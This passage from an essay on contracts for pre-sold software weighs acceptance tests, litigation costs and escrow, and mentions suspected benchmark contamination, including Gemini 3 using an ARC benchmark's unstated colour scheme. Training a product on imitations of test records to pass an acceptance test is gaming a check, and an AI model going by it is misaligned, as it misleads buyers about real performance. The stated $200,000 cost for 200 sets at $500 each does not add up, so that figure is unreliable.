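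The ban on seeing the records matters more than it may seem. ARC Prize suspects that some companies' models had trained, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own scheme for turning numbers into colours, which nobody had given it. Tallow's seller could obey the clause as written and still train the program on thousands of imitations of the test records. A judge can limit this by drawing the real records only after the seller has submitted its final version.

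### What the safeguards cost

The repaired clause is about twice as long as the original and still depends on a guess about what buyers will want in 2028. By then they may care more about spotting fraud than about monthly accounts. A seller held to the old test would have to spend money perfecting a function few customers use. Clause 5 lets the parties agree on something better, but with thousands of buyers, some will refuse or never reply, and the seller may have to maintain two standards.

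Testing is also expensive. If each accountant charged $500 for a set of accounts, the 200-set test would cost $200,000 and the 1,000-set version $1 million. Spread over 1,000 customers, that comes to $200 or $1,000 each. With only 50 customers, the larger test would cost $20,000 per customer, which is the full price of the product. Detailed acceptance tests therefore make sense for products with many buyers or a few very large contracts, and small sellers may need to share an industry test.

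Going to court is even more expensive. According to Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson et al*, the Auris case took more than four years of litigation, including a ten-day trial, before the Court of Chancery issued its opinion. The appeal added over a year. Shareholders claiming more than $1 billion could afford that, but someone who has paid $8,000 for a driving feature could not.

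Escrow takes away the money that made early selling attractive. In the example of the $8,000 product, a seller that could not use its customers' payments might have to borrow the $6,000 it needs for development. Interest at 10% a year for three years would take $1,986 of its $2,000 profit. A company as large as Tesla could finance the work itself, but a start-up might abandon a product that customers wanted. The agent could release part of the money at intermediate stages, such as a successful test on 50 sets of accounts. But each stage would need its own criteria, and buyers would lose any money already released if the seller then failed.
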